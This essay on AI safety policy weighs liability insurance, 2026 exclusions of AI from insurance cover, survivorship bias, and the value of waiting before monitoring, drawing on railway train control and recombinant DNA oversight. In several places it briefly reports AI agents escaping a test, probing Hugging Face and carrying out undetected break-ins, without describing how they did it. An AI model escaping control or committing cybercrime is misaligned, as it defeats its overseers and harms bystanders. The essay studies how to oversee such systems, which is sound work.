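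The example also shows how insurance can discourage monitoring. If the insurer can't tell whether the monitoring works, it has to charge the same premium either way. The developer then saves nothing on its premium by monitoring, and has less reason to monitor than when it was uninsured.

Trout concludes that insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that harm bystanders. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face the following summer. He sees less need for insurers in small failures that hurt customers, because customers can already take their business elsewhere.

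However, Trout does not expect the market to do this by itself. He proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Competing insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, and a single insurer would not face that competition. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be inspecting itself.

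The proposal resembles nuclear power insurance, where plant owners share an insurer and poor inspection ratings can raise their premiums. But Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20bn of cover, so the worst outcomes would remain uninsured. The largest developers could pay a $20bn claim themselves, so insurance would have to help them in other ways, such as by countering overconfidence or the pressure to race competitors. Insurance also covers only accidents, not deliberate misuse. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. He cites critics who point out that insurers have sometimes encouraged clients to meet requirements on paper or hide information instead of becoming safer.

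### What insurers covered in late 2026

Many insurers spent 2026 withdrawing cover for AI rather than demanding inspections. In January, Verisk, which writes the standard wording for much of American commercial insurance, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By September, thousands of policies carried such an exclusion (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). By November, exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

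The withdrawal was far from complete. *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (Jones Day, 2026) says that ordinary policies may still pay for an accident with a self-driving car or for discrimination by an AI hiring tool. Many policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) says this could lead to disputes over claims. Some insurers offer separate AI cover, but Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought it.

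Insurers mainly fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1m claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10m a year and will rarely pay more than $20m. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $10m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400m or $500m loss at one company but not a correlated failure like this.

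Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI. Frontier developers already had little cover for catastrophes. Trout says their policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and war-like acts, and cap what the insurer pays for any one claim.

An exclusion protects the insurer without making anyone safer. Hartford gave factory owners a reason to repair their boilers by making repairs a condition of cover. A company whose policy excludes all AI risks gets no insurance benefit from better monitoring, and its insurer has no reason to learn what good monitoring looks like. Insurers may cover AI again once they have enough data to set prices, but much of that data would have to come from the incident records that AI lacks.

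### The objection that little is under-built

Histories of safety institutions over-represent disasters. After an accident, investigators search the files and usually find a warning that somebody ignored, but they rarely search the files of companies that ignored a similar warning and had no accident.

Suppose 100 industries each ignore a warning, and five of them later have disasters that cost $1bn each. Monitoring would have cost $30m per industry and prevented half of the disasters. Nobody knew in advance which five industries to protect, so all 100 would have needed monitoring, at a cost of $3bn to save $2.5bn. Ignoring the warnings was therefore the right policy on average. It looks negligent to someone who studies only the five disasters, because monitoring those five industries would have cost $150m to save the same $2.5bn.

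Unnecessary precautions are also easy to forget, unless they do harm. In 1976, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. People remember the programme mainly because several hundred of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness.

The objection weakens the evidence from Three Mile Island and the 1974 crash near Dulles, which are known because they ended badly. It applies less to the research on American preparedness spending, which covered counties with and without serious damage, or to the Gujarat audit experiment, which did not select plants for having caused accidents. The record can also be biased in the opposite direction, because it omits failures that nobody detected. Several of the 2026 break-ins stayed hidden for months.

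A related argument is that waiting has value when nobody knows what to look for. Suppose an AI system could fail in one of two ways, which seem equally likely, and a monitor built for one would miss the other. A monitor costs $60m, and the right one would prevent $100m of losses over its lifetime. A developer that guesses today has an even chance of saving $100m, so its expected net loss is $10m. If it waits a year, learns which failure is the real danger and then builds the right monitor, it might lose $10m of the benefit to the delay but still make a net gain of $30m.

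This describes AI fairly well. A monitor designed in 2023 to catch chatbots giving dangerous advice would have been little use against agents that broke out of a test in 2026.

### The train control mandate

American railways are a strong example for those who favour waiting. Positive train control slows or stops a train when the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. According to NTSB (2021), the first accident the board investigated that such a system could have prevented was in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. The board recommended the technology the following year. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates the railways, replied that the number of accidents caused by incapacitated drivers was "so very small" (The Daily Beast, *America Could Stop Almost Half of Train Crashes*).

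Congress was already working on a mandate for train control in 2007, according to Popular Science's *How To Prevent America's Next Train Crash*. In September 2008, the driver of a commuter train missed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress ordered railways to install train control on many major routes by the end of 2015.

The regulator later estimated that this would cost about $13.2bn and bring safety benefits of about $674m. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) found flaws in the analysis. Some of the data were ten years old, and the regulator had not tested how uncertain its estimate of the benefits was. It had also left out possible gains such as fuel savings, because nobody knew whether they would happen. GAO still agreed that the costs probably exceeded the benefits, which would have to be about 20 times larger to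 match the costs.

The accident record also supports waiting. Over half a century, the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that train control could have prevented, which killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to Trains (2021). Even at $13m per life, close to the value US transport officials now use, the deaths come to about $4bn. Injuries and damage would add to that, but the total covers 50 years, and no system available in 1970 could have prevented all the accidents. The strongest counterargument is that past accidents may understate the worst case, such as a collision that releases toxic gas in a city.

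James Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, said on the same webcast that it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to move Congress. If the railway regulator's figures are even roughly right, that mentality both slowed Congress and, after the crash, led it to require a very expensive remedy that the regulator could not justify. The railways finished installing it in December 2020, five years after the original deadline.

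### What waiting can teach

Train control prevents accidents, but finding out why they happen was the job of the NTSB, which had been doing it since the late 1960s. The board's whole budget in 2008, for every kind of transport, was less than $100m. Its investigations showed Congress how many crashes train control could prevent, and the regulator could weigh this kind of information against the cost. The railways' long wait was therefore informed, and it is a much better argument against rushing into expensive prevention than against paying for investigators.

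People learn little by waiting if nobody keeps records. In the example of the two possible failures, the developer came out ahead only because it learned which one to worry about. If it had learned nothing, it would have faced the same bad bet a year later. Paying $5m to record and study early failures would be worthwhile, since the developer would still come out $25m ahead. Hardly anyone knew about the May 2026 probing of Hugging Face until September, so most people learned nothing by waiting through May and June.

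Oversight can supply the missing knowledge, as it did with recombinant DNA. Scientists working with the NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH had already begun to relax its rules by then, and it kept relaxing them for years. Critics can fairly say that the original rules were too strict and delayed useful research. But scientists learned this without an accident, and the NIH could loosen the rules as the evidence came in.

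Detecting AI failures can take significant staff time and reduce privacy, so the case for acting early is stronger for basic measures, such as keeping logs and reporting near misses, than for the most intensive monitoring.

The case for waiting also assumes that the losses in the meantime are bearable. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the AI system causes a $5bn catastrophe during the year of waiting, and that the right monitor would prevent it. A developer that guesses today has an even chance of having the right monitor, which is worth another $50m on average. Guessing is then worth $40m, compared with $30m for waiting, and becomes more attractive as the possible loss grows.

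People can abuse this reasoning by imagining a catastrophe big enough to justify almost any precaution. It is most convincing when the precaution is easy to reverse. For example, a developer that keeps its logs can still delete them later if it turns out not to need them, whereas deleting them is permanent.
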